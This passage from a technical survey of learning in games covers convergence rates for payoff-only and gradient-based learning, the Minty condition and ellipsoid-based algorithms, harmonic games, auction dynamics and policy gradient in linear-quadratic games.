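2. Draw a random direction z_i of length 1. If the action is a single number, z_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
3. Play x_i + δz_i and observe the resulting cost.
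4. Multiply the cost by z_i and by d_i/δ, where d_i is the number of entries in the action. This is the estimated slope.
5. Take a gradient step from x_i with this estimate.

In the two-firm market with both firms' base output at 5, the slope of firm 1's cost is 3. To keep the arithmetic simple, only firm 1 experiments in this example.

| Radius δ | Estimate after raising output | Estimate after lowering output | Average |
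|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | 12 | 3 |
| 0.5 | −16.5 | 22.5 | 3 |
| 0.1 | −96.9 | 102.9 | 3 |

The average is right in every row, although half of the individual estimates have the wrong sign. The average of the two estimates is [f(x + δ) − f(x − δ)]/(2δ), the slope of the line between the two points of the cost curve. This equals the true slope for quadratic costs and differs from it by at most order δ for other costs. That difference is the bias of the estimate. The variance grows as 1/δ² because the method divides the whole cost by δ, not just the change in cost. A small radius therefore gives little bias but a lot of noise. A large radius can increase the bias, and it also keeps the players about δ away from their base actions, because they play the perturbed ones.

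Firm 2 experiments too, which changes firm 1's profit. If the two directions are independent, this adds noise to firm 1's estimate but no bias. If the firms always experimented in the same direction, firm 1 would estimate (2q1 + q2 − 12) + q1, the effect of both firms' outputs rising together. With equal outputs, this is zero at 3 units each instead of 4. These outputs maximise the firms' joint profit, so the firms would reach the collusive outcome without intending to.

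Huck and colleagues studied a rule in 2004 in which each firm keeps changing its output in the same direction for as long as its profit rises. Bervoets, Bravo and Faure (2018) note in *Learning with Minimal Information in Continuous Games* that this rule leads to the joint-profit maximum rather than the Nash equilibrium.

Under their own rule, players explore at random and then move according to the change in payoff. Comparing two payoffs greatly reduces the noise. In the example, firm 1's cost at the base outputs is −10. If both firms then experiment with δ = 0.1 and firm 1 divides its change in cost by its own change in output, its four possible estimates are 8.2, 7.8, −2 and −2. Their average is again 3, and they stay bounded as δ shrinks. But both firms must stay at their base outputs in the same round, or firm 1 would mistake a move by firm 2 for the effect of its own. Bravo and colleagues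 use a single payoff to avoid this coordination.

### From one third to one half

Bravo and colleagues proved that in strongly monotone games the average squared distance between the players' actual actions and the equilibrium falls as t^(−1/3). Roughly, the bias contributes an error of order δ and the noise one of order 1/(tδ²), so both are of order t^(−1/3) when δ is t^(−1/3). Bravo and colleagues suspected that the gap between this rate and the single-player rate, t^(−1/2), could be closed.

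Drusvyatskiy, Fazel and Ratliff (2021), in *Improved Rates for Derivative Free Gradient Play in Strongly Monotone Games*, closed it without changing the method. A player's estimate is a noisy but unbiased slope of a slightly different cost, the original one averaged over the experiments. The players are therefore doing ordinary stochastic gradient play in a smoothed game. Its pseudo-gradient differs from F by at most a constant times δ, so by the bound d/μ from the third section its equilibrium lies at a distance of order δ from the true one. (The players also keep their base actions slightly inside the feasible sets, which moves the equilibrium by a similar amount.) The *squared* distance is then of order δ², not δ, and the total error is of order

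δ² + 1/(tδ²).

This is smallest when δ is of order t^(−1/4), which gives t^(−1/2). The proof also requires that the game Jacobian not change too abruptly, because otherwise the smoothed game might not be strongly monotone.

Lin and colleagues reached the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, without that assumption. Each player adapts its experiments to the feasible set, making large perturbations where there is room and small ones towards a nearby boundary. Their method came closer to equilibrium than that of Bravo and colleagues in tests on quantity competition and Kelly auctions, but each step takes more computation.

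No method can improve on this order. Ohad Shamir proved in 2013 that a single player who minimises a smooth, strongly convex cost and sees only noisy payoffs cannot do better than a squared distance from the minimiser of order n/√t, where n is the number of entries in the action. Lin and colleagues' method matches this bound up to logarithmic factors, so having opponents does not worsen the rate beyond those factors.

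These rates differ greatly in practice. For each guarantee, the table shows the factor by which the number of rounds must grow to halve the players' distance to the equilibrium.

| What each player observes | Guaranteed rate | Rounds needed to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact slope | geometric | a fixed number more |
| Slope with finite-variance errors | squared distance 1/t | 4 times as many |
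| Slope with heavy-tailed errors, p = 1.5 | distance t^(−1/3) | 8 times as many |
| Slope with long-memory errors, θ = 0.5 | squared distance t^(−1/2) | 16 times as many |
| Own payoff, Bravo and colleagues | squared distance t^(−1/3) | 64 times as many |
| Own payoff, later results | squared distance t^(−1/2) | 16 times as many |

Shared constraints slow learning from payoffs alone even further. For games with linear shared constraints, *Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games* (2025) proves convergence to the variational equilibrium at a rate of nearly t^(−1/4) when each player observes one payoff per round, and nearly t^(−1/2) with two. The method adds a player who chooses the constraint's multiplier. This player's cost function is linear in the multiplier, so the enlarged game is monotone but not strongly monotone, and the method needs Tikhonov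 regularisation.

### Seeing only the neighbours

A player who knows the formula for their own cost still needs to know the other players' actions to compute its slope. Tatarenko and colleagues study players who can communicate only with their neighbours in a network. Each player keeps estimates of everyone's actions and is certain only of their own. In every round, players average their estimates with their neighbours' estimates, and each takes a gradient step on their own action as if their estimates were correct.

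The process can stop only at the equilibrium. Player 1 stops revising its estimate of player 3's action only when that estimate equals a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' estimates. If every player except player 3 has stopped revising, and the network is connected, all the estimates must equal player 3's actual action. Each player then uses its true slope, so a profile that no gradient step changes is a Nash equilibrium.

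Even when a game is strongly monotone, the enlarged problem, whose unknowns are all the players' lists, may not be. Tatarenko and colleagues prove geometric convergence when it is strongly monotone, and also under the weaker restricted strong monotonicity defined in the fifth section. Under either condition, the players keep the type of rate they have with full information, but each must store and send a number for every player in the game.

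Players can also combine communication with payoff-only learning. Tatarenko, Zimmermann and Adamy (2021), in *Gradient Play in n-Cluster Games with Zero-Order Information*, consider teams that compete with one another, as in an electricity market with unknown prices. Members of a team share information with their neighbours in the team but not with other teams, and each sees only the value of their own cost. If the game between the teams is strictly monotone and the action sets are bounded, play converges to the unique equilibrium with probability 1, though the proof gives no convergence rate.

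### An equilibrium that moves

The equilibrium can change, for example when demand in a market varies with the seasons, and a player whose steps shrink can then fall behind. Suppose the player has cost x²/2, but the minimum moves to the right by v in each round. With steps 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the player's position is the average of all past minima, which is only about half as far along as the current one, so the gap grows in every round.

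A fixed step keeps the lag bounded. If the equilibrium moves by at most v per round, the players in the game (3, −3) with h = 0.1 and exact slopes end up no more than about 19.5v behind it. Noisy slopes make the choice of step harder, because larger steps follow the equilibrium more closely but amplify the errors. For small steps, the average squared distance is at most of the order of

v²/(hμ)² + hσ²/μ.

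The best h is proportional to v^(2/3), and the remaining distance is proportional to v^(1/3). The distance therefore doubles when the equilibrium moves eight times as fast.

*Learning in Time-Varying Games* (Duvocelle, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2018) gives results for players who see noisy slopes of their payoff functions or only their payoffs. If the game settles to a strictly monotone limit, play converges to the limit's equilibrium with probability 1. If the game never settles but remains strongly monotone, the players' average distance from the moving equilibrium goes to zero, provided the game changes slowly enough.

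The payoff-only rate in the second case is slow. Suppose the total change over T rounds grows as T^φ, with φ below 1. According to the summary in *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Monotone Games under Bandit Feedback* (Dong, Wang and Yu, 2024), the error then falls as T^(−(1 − φ)/5). With φ = 1/2 this is T^(−1/10), so halving the error takes 1,024 times as many rounds.

### Which constants must the players know?

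Most of these rates depend on steps that suit the game, and the right steps depend mainly on μ. With steps a/t and noisy slopes, the 1/t rate requires a to be greater than 1/(2μ). For the earlier player with cost x²/2, μ = 1 and the ideal a is 1. If the steps are ten times too large, this player needs about five times as many rounds in the long run. If they are ten times too small, the squared distance falls only as t^(−0.2), so halving the distance takes 1,024 times as many rounds instead of four times as many. Players who are unsure of μ should therefore assume a low value.

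Players can also shrink their steps slightly more slowly than 1/t, for example as 1/t^0.9. The average squared distance to the equilibrium then falls as 1/t^0.9 whatever μ is. This rate is slightly worse than 1/t, and if L is large, the players overshoot for a long time at first.

Payoff-only methods need more information:

| Method | What the players must know to set their steps |
|---|---|
| Bravo and colleagues | a lower bound on μ |
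| Drusvyatskiy and colleagues | μ, how fast the slopes and the game Jacobian can change, the size of the action sets, the number of players and the target accuracy |
| Lin and colleagues | μ and a bound on the payoffs |
| Dong and colleagues | a lower bound on the curvature of the players' own costs |

*Finite-Time Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Agent Learning in Games* (2020) noted that the theory of games still had no fully adaptive method, meaning one that needs no such constants. *Adaptive, Doubly Optimal No-Regret Learning in Strongly Monotone and Exp-Concave Games* (2023) supplies one for players who see their slopes. It is doubly optimal because, up to logarithmic factors, it gives a player the lowest possible regret against arbitrary opponents and converges as fast as possible when all players use it.

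The payoff-only methods in the table that reach the t^(−1/2) rate all need μ or a similar constant as an input. Players who know no such constant can still use the method of Bravo and colleagues with steps 1/t and radius t^(−1/3), each scaled by any positive number. Their actions then converge to the equilibrium with probability 1 in every strictly monotone game with bounded action sets, but with no guaranteed rate.

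## What can be guaranteed when monotonicity fails altogether?

When F is continuous and the feasible set is bounded, the VI has a solution even without monotonicity, but finding one can be hard. Call x an ε-solution if ⟨F(x), y − x⟩ ≥ −ε for every feasible y. According to *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2026), finding an ε-solution is PPAD-hard even when F is linear and ε is a fixed constant.

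PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, which one can reach by following a path through a huge network. Each step is easy, but there may be exponentially many. The class includes finding a Nash equilibrium of a finite two-player game. A PPAD-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in the class, so a method that solved it in polynomial time (time bounded by a power of the problem's size) would let us solve them all in polynomial time. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

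The difficulty comes from the number of variables. An analyst can check every point on a fine grid when there are three variables, but with 30 variables, even a grid with ten values per variable has 10^30 points.

### Players who ignore one another's costs

Hardness of computation does not rule out a learning rule that gets there eventually, after exponentially many steps. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, give a different kind of obstacle. They call a learning rule uncoupled if each player's motion depends on the current profile and on that player's own cost function, but not on the other players' cost functions. Gradient play is uncoupled. Their theorem assumes that:

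- players move in continuous time, without randomness or memory, and their velocities are smooth functions of the profile;
- every game in the family considered has exactly one equilibrium;
- convergence means that every path reaches the equilibrium and that small deviations from it die out exponentially.

Under these assumptions, for some families of games, no uncoupled rule converges in every game. In one such family, three players sit in a circle, and each shows heads or tails and wants to differ from the next player. Player 1 earns a₁ for heads against tails, 1 for tails against heads, and nothing for a match. If player 2 shows heads with probability p, player 1 is willing to randomise only when a₁(1 − p) = p, which gives p = 0.5 when a₁ = 1 and p ≈ 0.524 when a₁ = 1.1. Player 2's equilibrium strategy depends on player 1's payoffs, not on player 2's own.

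Suppose a₁ = 1.1 and everyone is at equilibrium, with player 2 at rest at 0.524. If a₁ returns to its original value of 1 and all strategies stay the same, player 2's velocity is still zero, because player 2's rule does not involve a₁. The same holds for every a₁ near 1, so in the original game player 2's velocity is zero whenever p is near 0.5 and the others are at 0.5. The derivative of player 2's velocity with respect to p is therefore zero at equilibrium. The same argument applies to the other two players.

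The matrix of derivatives of the three velocities then has only zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to zero. Small deviations die out exponentially only if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, which is impossible if they sum to zero.

Hart and Mas-Colell also give a continuous game in which each player's cost is strongly convex in their own action. Two players choose points in a disc. Near the centre, each wants to be in the same direction as the other but twice as far out. Further out, the point each player wants to choose rotates, which leaves the centre as the only equilibrium. Every uncoupled rule that meets their conditions in the family's other games makes this equilibrium unstable.

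The theorem does not contradict the guarantees for strongly monotone games, because the games in its proof are not strongly monotone. It also does not exclude rules that use randomness and memory. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell show that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach a pure equilibrium, if the game has one. However, *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that, with two actions per player, any uncoupled rule can need exponentially many rounds in the number of players to get within a certain constant error of equilibrium.

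Players can fail to settle stably at equilibrium even if their rule need not be uncoupled and may use everyone's costs. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, show this for every continuous, deterministic and memoryless rule, using a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop. If every path settled on the loop in a stable way, the loop would share certain topological properties with the set of all strategy profiles. It does not, because the loop has a hole and the set of all profiles has none. So under any such rule, play from some starting points never reaches the loop, or the players can drift around it or away from it.

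This result needs a strong definition of convergence and a degenerate game, one with a numerical coincidence in its payoffs. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out that a trivial rule, "walk straight to one particular equilibrium", converges in every game, but players can't take a step without already knowing where that equilibrium is. They conjecture that finding the equilibrium is the real obstacle, and that if players could compute the steps of some convergent rule in polynomial time, every PPAD problem would have a polynomial-time method. They prove hardness only for two families of rules and for rules with an easily computed measure of progress.

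Guarantees therefore need some structure in the game, though it can be weaker than monotonicity.

### The Minty condition

The Minty condition asks for a feasible point x* such that

⟨F(x), x − x*⟩ ≥ 0 for every feasible x.

The Minty condition requires ⟨F(x), x − x*⟩ ≥ 0 at every profile x, while the VI has F(x*) in place of F(x) and so constrains the slopes only at x*. Under the Minty condition, players who follow −F in continuous time never get farther from x*, because |x − x*|² changes at the rate −2⟨F(x), x − x*⟩, which is never positive.

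If F is monotone, every solution x* of the VI is a Minty point, because ⟨F(x), x − x*⟩ ≥ ⟨F(x*), x − x*⟩ ≥ 0. Conversely, if F is continuous, every Minty point solves the VI. This follows from applying the Minty inequality at x* + t(y − x*), dividing by t and letting t go to zero.

A Minty point is a Nash equilibrium even when the costs are not convex. If only player i deviates from x*, the inequality implies that player i's cost never decreases along the straight line from x*_i.

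Suppose two players choose x and y between 0 and 1, with costs x(2 − y) and y(2 − x). Each does best to choose 0, whatever the other does. Here F = (2 − y, 2 − x). The game is not monotone, because both components of F fall from 2 to 1 as the actions move from (0, 0) to (1, 1). But (0, 0) is a Minty point, because neither component is ever negative. More generally, if each player has a fixed action and their cost never falls as they move away from it, whatever the others do, those actions together form a Minty point.

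| Game | ⟨F(x), x − x*⟩ at its equilibrium | Monotone? | Minty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling game (costs 3xy and −3xy) | 0 | yes | yes |
| One player, cost x² − 3 cos x | at least 1.3x² | no | yes |
| Costs x(2 − y) and y(2 − x) | 2x + 2y − 2xy | no | yes |
| Test game (5, 0) | x² + 5xy + y² | no | no |
| Circle of three players, k = 3 | −1 at (1, −1, 0) | no | no |

When F is linear and the equilibrium lies in the interior, the inner product is vᵀSv with v = x − x*, so the Minty condition is equivalent to monotonicity. It can hold without monotonicity only when F is nonlinear or the equilibrium is on the boundary. Weights can also help. For example, the test game (5, 0) satisfies the condition once player 2's weight is large enough.

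The Minty condition is enough for the extragradient method. With w as the trial point and a step size h below 1/L, each step satisfies

|z⁺ − x*|² ≤ |z − x*|² − (1 − h²L²)|z − w|².

The players therefore get closer to x* until the trial step no longer moves them, which happens only at a solution of the VI. Adding up these decreases shows that after T steps, the shortest trial step so far is of order 1/√T.

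### An ellipsoid with a trial step

A rate of 1/√T means that a thousandfold gain in accuracy takes a million times as many steps. Anagnostides and colleagues give the first algorithm under the Minty condition whose running time grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, and polynomially with the number of variables d. It adapts the ellipsoid method, a classic algorithm of convex optimisation:

1. Enclose the feasible set X in an ellipsoid and take its centre a. If a lies outside X, cut off the half that contains no point of X and start again with a smaller ellipsoid.
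2. If a is an ε-solution of the VI, stop. Checking this only takes minimising a linear function over X.
3. Otherwise take a trial step to ã = P(a − F(a)/(2L)) and compute F(ã).
4. Keep the half of the ellipsoid where ⟨F(ã), x − a⟩ ≤ 0, enclose it in a new ellipsoid and repeat.

The ellipsoid method needs a convex set. The Minty points form one but the solutions of the VI need not, so the algorithm narrows its search around the Minty points. It tests only for solutions of the VI, because these are easy to recognise and nobody knows an efficient way to recognise a Minty point.

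Each cut shrinks the volume by a factor of at least e^(1/(5d)). If there were a lower limit on the volume, the algorithm would have to stop, but the Minty points may form a set with no volume, such as a single point. Cutting with F(a) therefore does not work, and Anagnostides and colleagues give an example in which it fails. The trial step solves the problem because it leaves a margin. For any Minty point x*,

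⟨F(ã), a − x*⟩ ≥ ⟨F(ã), a − ã⟩ ≥ 2L|a − ã|² − L|a − ã|² = L|a − ã|².

The first inequality is the Minty condition at ã. In the second, the term 2L|a − ã|² comes from the projection, and L|a − ã|² bounds the effect of the change in F between a and ã. If a is not an ε-solution, the trial step has length at least ε/(B + 4RL), where B bounds |F| and R is the radius of a ball containing X. Every Minty point is therefore at least a fixed distance from each cut, so the ellipsoid always contains a small ball.

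For ten variables between −1 and 1, with B = L = 1, the proof's upper bound on the number of steps is about 13,600 for ε = 0.001 and 20,500 for ε = 0.000001. The method is for an analyst who can compute every player's slope, and is not a learning rule for the players. It also returns a solution of the VI, which may not be a Nash equilibrium if the costs are not convex. No efficient method finds the Minty points themselves, since even with one variable this takes on the order of 1/ε evaluations of F.

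### How can one tell whether the condition holds?

Deciding whether a Minty point exists is coNP-complete. A "no" answer therefore always has a short proof, but no polynomial-time method can decide every case unless P = NP. Anagnostides and colleagues start from the known hard problem of deciding whether a function f(x, y) that is linear in x and in y ever exceeds a value v on a box.

Deciding whether f(x, y) exceeds a value v anywhere can be reduced to deciding whether a two-player game has a Minty point. Player 1 can take a safe payoff v or play for f(x, y), while player 2's payoff is always zero. Player 2 also has an option that gives player 1 a payoff of −2 unless player 1 plays safe. Because only player 1 has anything at stake, a Minty point exists exactly when player 1 has a strategy that is best whatever player 2 does. If f never exceeds v, playing safe is such a strategy. If f exceeds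 v somewhere, no such strategy exists, because playing safe is not best at that point and every other strategy does worse than playing safe against player 2's special option.

For a finite game whose payoffs fit in an explicit table, the question is easy, because it reduces to a linear program.

### Expected variational inequalities

When the ellipsoid algorithm fails to find an ε-solution, it returns a proof that no Minty point exists. The proof is a solution to a relaxed problem that Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Variational Inequalities*, introduced. Instead of one profile, it asks for a probability distribution over profiles such that

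E⟨F(x), y − x⟩ ≥ −ε for every feasible y,

where E is the average over profiles x drawn from the distribution. Zhang and colleagues show that one can always solve this problem in polynomial time, even if F is not monotone.

In a finite game, a solution is like a mediator who draws a profile at random and recommends it to the players. The players' total gain from each committing in advance to a fixed strategy instead is at most ε. This is a weaker form of correlated equilibrium, in which the players' choices may depend on a common signal. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules can reach correlated equilibria but cannot always reach Nash equilibria.

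Two drivers choose positions x and y between −1 (left) and 1 (right), and each has cost −xy. If a traffic sign shows (1, 1) or (−1, −1) with equal probability and both drivers follow it, each has a cost of −1. A driver who instead picks any fixed position while the other follows the sign has an average cost of 0. The two drivers' losses from deviating sum to 2, so the expected VI holds with ε = −2. Solutions with negative ε are called strict.

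If a strict solution exists, there is no Minty point. A Minty point x* would satisfy ⟨F(x), x* − x⟩ ≤ 0 at every profile x, so the average of this quantity under any distribution would also be at most zero. Deviating to x* would then not leave the players worse off in total, which contradicts strictness. Conversely, if there is no Minty point, the minimax theorem implies that a strict solution exists.

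The algorithm builds its distribution from the trial points. Once the ellipsoid is small enough, every feasible point violates the Minty inequality at some trial point by a fixed margin, so some mixture of the trial points is a strict solution. The algorithm therefore returns either an ε-solution of the VI or a strict solution of the expected VI, with a margin of order ε². Finding an ε-solution is PPAD-hard and deciding whether a strict solution exists is NP-complete, but the algorithm finds one or the other in polynomial time.

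Even if a game has no Minty points, the algorithm may not produce a certificate. In the driving game, it starts at the centre of the square, (0, 0), where both drivers randomise evenly, and stops immediately because this point is an equilibrium.

### Weak Minty conditions

*Efficient Methods for Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization* (2020) relaxes the Minty condition. For problems without constraints, the weak Minty condition requires only

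⟨F(x), x − x*⟩ ≥ −ρ|F(x)|² for every x,

for some small ρ > 0. Following −F may now lead away from x*, but only to a limited extent. The circle of three players with k = 3 satisfies this condition with ρ = 1/14 if the actions have no limits. Players who use gradient play spiral away from its equilibrium, and so do players who use the extragradient method with the same step size for the trial step and the actual step. They converge if the trial step is longer:

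| Trial step size | Actual step size | Change in the rotating part of the deviation per step |
|---|---|---|
| none (gradient play) | 0.1 | grows 8% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | grows 5% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | shrinks 3% |
| 0.05 | any | grows |

The trial step moves the players along the rotation, and the gradients at the trial point pull them inwards. This pull grows with the length of the step, and below about 0.077 it is weaker than the outward push. Overcoming the push with a longer step does not contradict Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem, because each player's motion depends on the others' trial actions, and therefore on the others' costs.

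Shrinking the steps over time, the usual remedy for noisy gradients, therefore fails here. In *Solving stochastic weak Minty variational inequalities without increasing batch size*, Pethick, Fercoq and colleagues (2023) keep one of the two step sizes fixed, shrink only the other, and prove convergence with probability 1. *Accelerated Algorithms for Constrained Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization and Comonotone Inclusion* (2022) gives a rate of 1/√T for methods of this kind with exact gradients. The ellipsoid algorithm also works under a version of the weak Minty condition for constrained problems, but only if ρ is at most 1/(72R²L).

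### Harmonic games

In some finite games, the Minty condition holds with equality once each player's cost has a suitable weight:

Σ m_i⟨F_i(x), x_i − x*_i⟩ = 0 for every x.

Here F_i is player i's part of the pseudo-gradient, each m_i is positive, and x* gives every action a positive probability. These are the harmonic games, which model players with conflicting interests. Two-player zero-sum games are harmonic if they have an equilibrium that uses every action. Every finite game is the sum of a harmonic game and a potential game, apart from payoff changes that do not affect the equilibria.

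Let three players choose numbers x, y and z between −1 and 1, where each number is the player's probability of heads minus their probability of tails. Players 1 and 2 both have cost xyz, and player 3 has cost −xyz, so F = (yz, xz, −xy). Multiplying each player's number by their component of F and adding the products with weights 1, 1 and 2 gives xyz + xyz − 2xyz = 0, so the game is harmonic. It is not zero-sum, and no weights make it monotone. The equilibria are exactly the profiles in which at least two players choose 0, so they do not form a convex set, as they would in a monotone game.

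In continuous time, the weighted distance to x* stays constant, just as in the circling game. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) studies the family of rules, including multiplicative weights, that cycles in zero-sum games. Under a mild regularity condition on the game, players who add an optimistic or extragradient correction and keep their steps small converge to an equilibrium at a geometric rate. This rate depends on constants of the game and could be slow. Which equilibrium the players reach depends on where they start.

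Without the correction, the players move away from equilibrium at a geometric rate, at least in harmonic games where each player's costs are sums over pairs of players. The proof for the corrected rules uses an energy that stays constant in continuous time. Steps that use the slopes at the next profile reduce this energy, and the corrected rules approximate those steps closely enough to reduce it too.

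### Auctions and price competition

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Neither monotonicity nor the Minty condition holds there, yet bidders who learn by following gradients reach equilibrium in simulations. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Gradient Learning in Möbius Pricing Games* (Bichler, Hierhager and Höhener, 2026) proves that bidders reach equilibrium if their strategies are identical to one another throughout learning.

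Suppose two bidders have private values between 0 and 1, all equally likely. A strategy is now a function α that gives a bid α(v) for every value v. Raising the bid slightly costs the bidder more when they win, which happens with probability v, but makes a win more likely. If both bidders use α and follow their gradients, α(v) changes at the rate

−v + (v − α(v))/α′(v),

where α′ is the slope of the strategy. This rate is zero for every v when α(v) = v/2, the equilibrium. If the bidders start by bidding a fraction c of their value, c changes at the rate (1 − 2c)/c. It falls when c is above 1/2 and rises when c is below.

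For other starting strategies, Bichler and colleagues track the error α(v) − v/2. The dynamics shift the errors towards higher v and shrink them at the same time. The shift has no effect where the error is largest, so the largest error falls. But the average squared error, which one would track in the usual proofs, can rise.

The result covers any continuous starting strategy in which bids never fall as values rise and no bidder bids above their value. With two bidders the largest error falls exponentially, but with n ≥ 3 it falls as t^(−1/(n − 2)), so with five bidders, halving the error means running the dynamics eight times as long. The class also includes price competition for a fixed demand, but not all-pay auctions or, in the versions studied, price competition where buyers' demand depends on price.

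The players update one common strategy. If they started with different strategies, or saw different errors in their gradients, they would no longer share a strategy. Bichler and colleagues leave open whether independent learners would still converge.

### Near a single equilibrium

A game that is not monotone everywhere can still be strongly monotone near an equilibrium. If the game Jacobian J is continuous and all eigenvalues of S are positive at an interior equilibrium x*, then F is strongly monotone on some ball around x*. Gradient play that starts in this ball and uses small steps gets closer to x* at every step, so it stays in the ball and converges to x* at a geometric rate.

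Suppose player 1 chooses x at cost x²/2 − xg(y) and player 2 chooses y at cost y²/2 − yg(x), where g(t) = 2t/(1 + t²). Their best replies are then g(y) and g(x), and the game has three equilibria: (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). At (1, 1), J is the identity matrix, and the game is strongly monotone wherever x and y are both at least 0.5. Players who start within 0.5 of (1, 1) therefore converge to it. At (0, 0), J has the eigenvalue −1, so players move away unless they start on the line y = −x.

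Weaker conditions are enough for local convergence, but they do not guarantee that the limit is an equilibrium. With small enough steps, gradient play converges locally to any interior point where F is zero and all eigenvalues of J have positive real parts. Suppose the costs are

- player 1: −x²/2 + 2xy
- player 2: 3y²/2 − 2xy

Then J has rows (−1, 2) and (−2, 3), and both its eigenvalues are 1, so the players converge to (0, 0). But when y = 0, player 1's cost is −x²/2, which is highest at 0, so player 1 settles on the worst action available nearby. If player 1 moves away, player 2 follows and reverses the sign of the slope of player 1's cost before player 1 can get far. If both actions must lie between −1 and 1, the game has no Nash equilibrium, but gradient play still converges.

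This case can be detected from the curvature of each player's own cost at the limit, which is −1 for player 1. Positive curvature for every player at an interior limit shows only that the limit is a local Nash equilibrium. Arefizadeh and Nedić give a condition that rules out better actions further away. It is a version of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, whose basic form requires the squared slope of a player's cost to be at least a positive constant times the amount by which the cost exceeds its minimum. The slope can then be zero only where the cost is at its minimum, even if the cost is not convex.

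## Do the guarantees carry over to neural networks and reinforcement learners?

The guarantees carry over only in part. So far, players have adjusted their actions directly. Training a neural network instead adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. A cost that is convex in the network's actions is usually not convex in its parameters.

### Actions and parameters

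Strong monotonicity can hold in a player's action but fail in the parameters of the network that produces it. Suppose a single player has cost (x − 1)²/2, which is strongly convex in the action x, and a network with two parameters, u and v, produces x = uv. The cost is then (uv − 1)²/2, with slopes v(uv − 1) in u and u(uv − 1) in v. Every pair with uv = 1 is a minimum. Both slopes are also zero at (0, 0), where the cost is 1/2, so a player who starts there and follows the gradient never moves. Strong monotonicity allows at most one point where all slopes are zero, so it fails in the parameters.

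Large networks have the same redundancy, because many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Networks that output probabilities have a further problem. They often use the sigmoid, x = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which turns any number θ into a number between 0 and 1. Its slope is 1/4 at θ = 0 but only 0.0066 at θ = 5, where x = 0.993. A smooth cost in x is therefore almost flat in θ when θ is large. Strong monotonicity requires the slopes to keep growing with distance.

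The chain rule shows how this affects learning. Let player i's outputs be x_i = g_i(θ_i), and let M_i be the matrix of derivatives of g_i. If F_i is player i's part of the pseudo-gradient in terms of outputs, the gradient with respect to the parameters is M_iᵀF_i. Continuous gradient play on the parameters moves the outputs with velocity

−M_iM_iᵀF_i.

With one parameter and one output, M_iM_iᵀ is the squared slope of g_i. It acts like the learning speeds in the fifth section, but it changes as the player moves. With a sigmoid, the same F_i moves the output about 1,400 times faster at x = 0.5 than at x = 0.993. The earlier convergence proof does not apply here because it needs fixed speeds.

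### Linear-quadratic games

A reinforcement learning agent learns a policy, a rule that turns the state of its environment into an action. Policy gradient methods move the policy's parameters down the gradient of the agent's long-run cost, so a group of agents using them does gradient play on parameters. Each agent treats the others as part of its environment, which is correct only while they keep their policies fixed (Garrido-Merchán, 2026, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*).

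Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, studied policy gradient in one of the simplest settings with a changing state. The state z is a vector that follows

z(t + 1) = Az(t) + B₁u₁(t) + B₂u₂(t),

where u_i is player i's control. In every round each player pays a quadratic cost on the state and on their own control. Player i uses the policy u_i = −K_i z and learns the matrix K_i.

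If the other player's policy is fixed, the state depends linearly on a player's own controls, so the player's cost is convex in those controls, but it is not convex in K_i. For example, suppose a player can replace a state (z₁, z₂) by any linear function of it. The rules that give (4z₂, 0) and (0, 4z₁) each bring the state to zero in two rounds. Their average gives (2z₂, 2z₁), which doubles the length of the state every round. The cost is therefore finite for both rules but infinite for their average.

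Even so, every quasi-Nash point in these games is a Nash equilibrium. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that all players' slopes are zero exactly at the Nash equilibria, provided the initial states vary in every direction. When the other players' policies are fixed, each player faces a single-player control problem, and Maryam Fazel and colleagues showed in 2018 that a policy with zero slope is optimal in such a problem.

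Policy gradient can still miss the equilibrium. The main theorem covers equilibria at which the game Jacobian, taken with respect to the parameters, has some eigenvalues with negative real parts and others with positive ones. Near such a saddle point, the set of starting profiles from which gradient play converges to it has zero volume, so players who start at random almost surely move away. In the proof, every path that converges to the saddle point must end up on a surface of lower dimension, and the set of points that gradient steps carry onto that surface also has zero volume.

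This argument is sound if all players use the same step size, but it may fail if their step sizes differ greatly. For example, the equilibrium of the three-player circle in the fifth section is a saddle when the step sizes are equal, but it becomes stable when one player's step size is much larger than the others'.

To see how common saddles are, Mazumdar and colleagues generated games with two players, two state variables and one control per player, so each player learned two numbers. They varied player 2's effect on the first state variable (b) and its cost weights on the second state variable (q) and on its own control (r). For each setting, they drew 1,000 matrices A, with all four entries chosen at random between 0 and 1, then computed an equilibrium for each matrix and checked the eigenvalues.

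| Setting | Share of games with a saddle at the equilibrium |
|---|---|
| b = 0, all tested values of q and r | at least 5% |
| b = 0, q = 0.01, r near 0.35 | about 25%, the highest share |
| q = 0.01, r = 0.1, b from −0.5 to 0.5 | none |

The first and third rows give different results for b = 0, q = 0.01, r = 0.1, a case both include. The shares also depend on the family of games, so the 25% figure does not estimate how often policy gradient fails elsewhere.

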